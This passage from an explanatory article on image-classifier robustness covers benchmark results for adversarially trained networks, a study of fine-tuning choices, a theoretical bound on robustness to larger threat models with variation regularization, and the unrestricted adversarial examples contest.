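| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| L2, 5 | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The adversarially trained networks do worse than the ordinary one against random changes, but better when changes of the same kinds are chosen to cause the most errors. Much of their disadvantage against random changes comes from lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, of which the L-infinity network classifies only 54.5% correctly. AugMix would be the better choice for someone who expects bad weather but no attacker.

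An attacker can also start from a picture that is already corrupted. Li's team ran the standard 8/255 attack on such pictures, and robust accuracy dropped by 30 points in fog and 32 points when contrast changed. Gaussian noise lowered it by nine points on average, but by 46 points for HAT, a method whose network ranks 22nd on the standard test. That network fell to 57th when the ranking included unforeseen attacks and shifted pictures.

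### Which training choices broaden robustness

Many developers take a network already trained on a large collection of pictures and adapt it to their own small dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines this practice using 40 pretrained networks, two forms of adversarial training, three ways of adapting the network and six datasets, for a total of 1,440 combinations. All training used L-infinity changes of up to 4/255.

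The study tests the networks on 23 types of perturbation: 11 common corruptions, and AutoAttack's four attacks in each of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. Only the corruptions and the L2 and L1 attacks were new to the networks. The results therefore concern a narrower kind of unforeseen change than the fog, warps and polygons in the other benchmarks.

TRADES gave better results than standard adversarial training overall, especially in large networks. Updating the whole network worked better than updating only its last layer. With enough computation, convolutional networks given ordinary pretraining on large labelled datasets often did best. Networks already made robust by L-infinity training before adaptation had the advantage only when computation was scarce, and they gained little from greater size.

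Li's team found that vision transformers exceeded the trend line by more than any other design they tested, which conflicts with the result favoring convolutional networks. The two studies used different training data, starting points and attacks, any of which could explain the disagreement.

### When robustness should extend to a larger threat model

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a theoretical condition for robustness to carry over. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T a larger set that contains it. The theory divides a network into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer that turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h measures how far apart the features of two permitted versions of the same picture can be, averaged over pictures:

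$$V(h,S) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in S(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2 .$$

If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

$$L_T - L_S \le c\,V(h,T),$$

where c limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. The reasoning is short. The most damaging picture in T and the most damaging one in S both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the largest distance within T. The loss can then differ by at most c times that distance.

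The requirement that T contain S is easy to meet, since T can consist of all noise within 8/255 together with all rotations up to 30 degrees. It is harder to deal with the fact that a developer doesn't know T and can only measure variation over S. The theory must therefore also assume that features that vary little over S vary only to a limited extent over T. This holds for features that are linear in the pixel values when T is a larger L-infinity budget, because doubling the budget doubles the variation.

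Deep networks can violate the assumption. When a black pixel is perturbed, the output of the MNIST filters that Tramèr and Boneh found stays constant within the training budget but varies considerably beyond it.

Variation regularization, which follows from the theory, adds the variation over S to the training loss, so the network learns to keep both its features and its answers steady. The penalty can reduce accuracy, because a network that gave every picture the same features would have no variation but could not classify anything. The table shows the results from Li's team on CIFAR-10. PAT stands for perceptual adversarial training, and the last column averages the results for warping, recoloring and the two perceptual attacks.

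| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity, 8/255 | Four attacks outside the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 49.4% | 19.1% |
| With variation regularization, ResNet-18 | 72.9% | 48.9% | 24.8% |
| PAT with AlexNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| PAT with variation regularization, ResNet-50 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 55.0% |

For the ResNet-18, the regularization raised accuracy against the four attacks by 5.7 points and lowered it on unaltered images by 10.5 points. The standard score barely changed, so it doesn't indicate either effect. Combining the regularization with PAT gave the best result in the table, but PAT trains on perceptual attacks, so two of the four were not truly unforeseen. Kaufmann's attacks are a fairer test of the combination. On ImageNet-100, PAT alone had 26.2% accuracy against them and the combination had 29.5%, but the combination lowered accuracy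 on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

### A contest with no norm

The makers of all these benchmarks still chose which attacks to include. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture. A defense had to decide whether each picture showed a bird or a bicycle, and could abstain when unsure. An attacker could break a defense with a single picture if every human judge put it in one class and the defense confidently put it in the other.

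Attackers would have full access to each defense. The rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, to stop defenders from abstaining on everything. Half of the prize money would go to the first defense that survived 90 days. Human judges replaced a norm, so the contest didn't need a perturbation budget or an original picture to measure changes from.

The organizers first held a warm-up with fixed attacks, to make sure that defenders could beat those before attackers were free to choose their own. The table shows each network's accuracy on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about.

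| Network | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES entry, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato's entry, December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of general robustness. Brown and colleagues had predicted that many defenses would overfit to the fixed attacks, on purpose or by accident, and fail against others. The attacks were public, so defenders could prepare for them.

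After Qin and Uesato's entry, the organizers announced on the contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full, unrestricted contest. The notice was still there in November 2025, almost six years later, so the full contest had apparently never begun.
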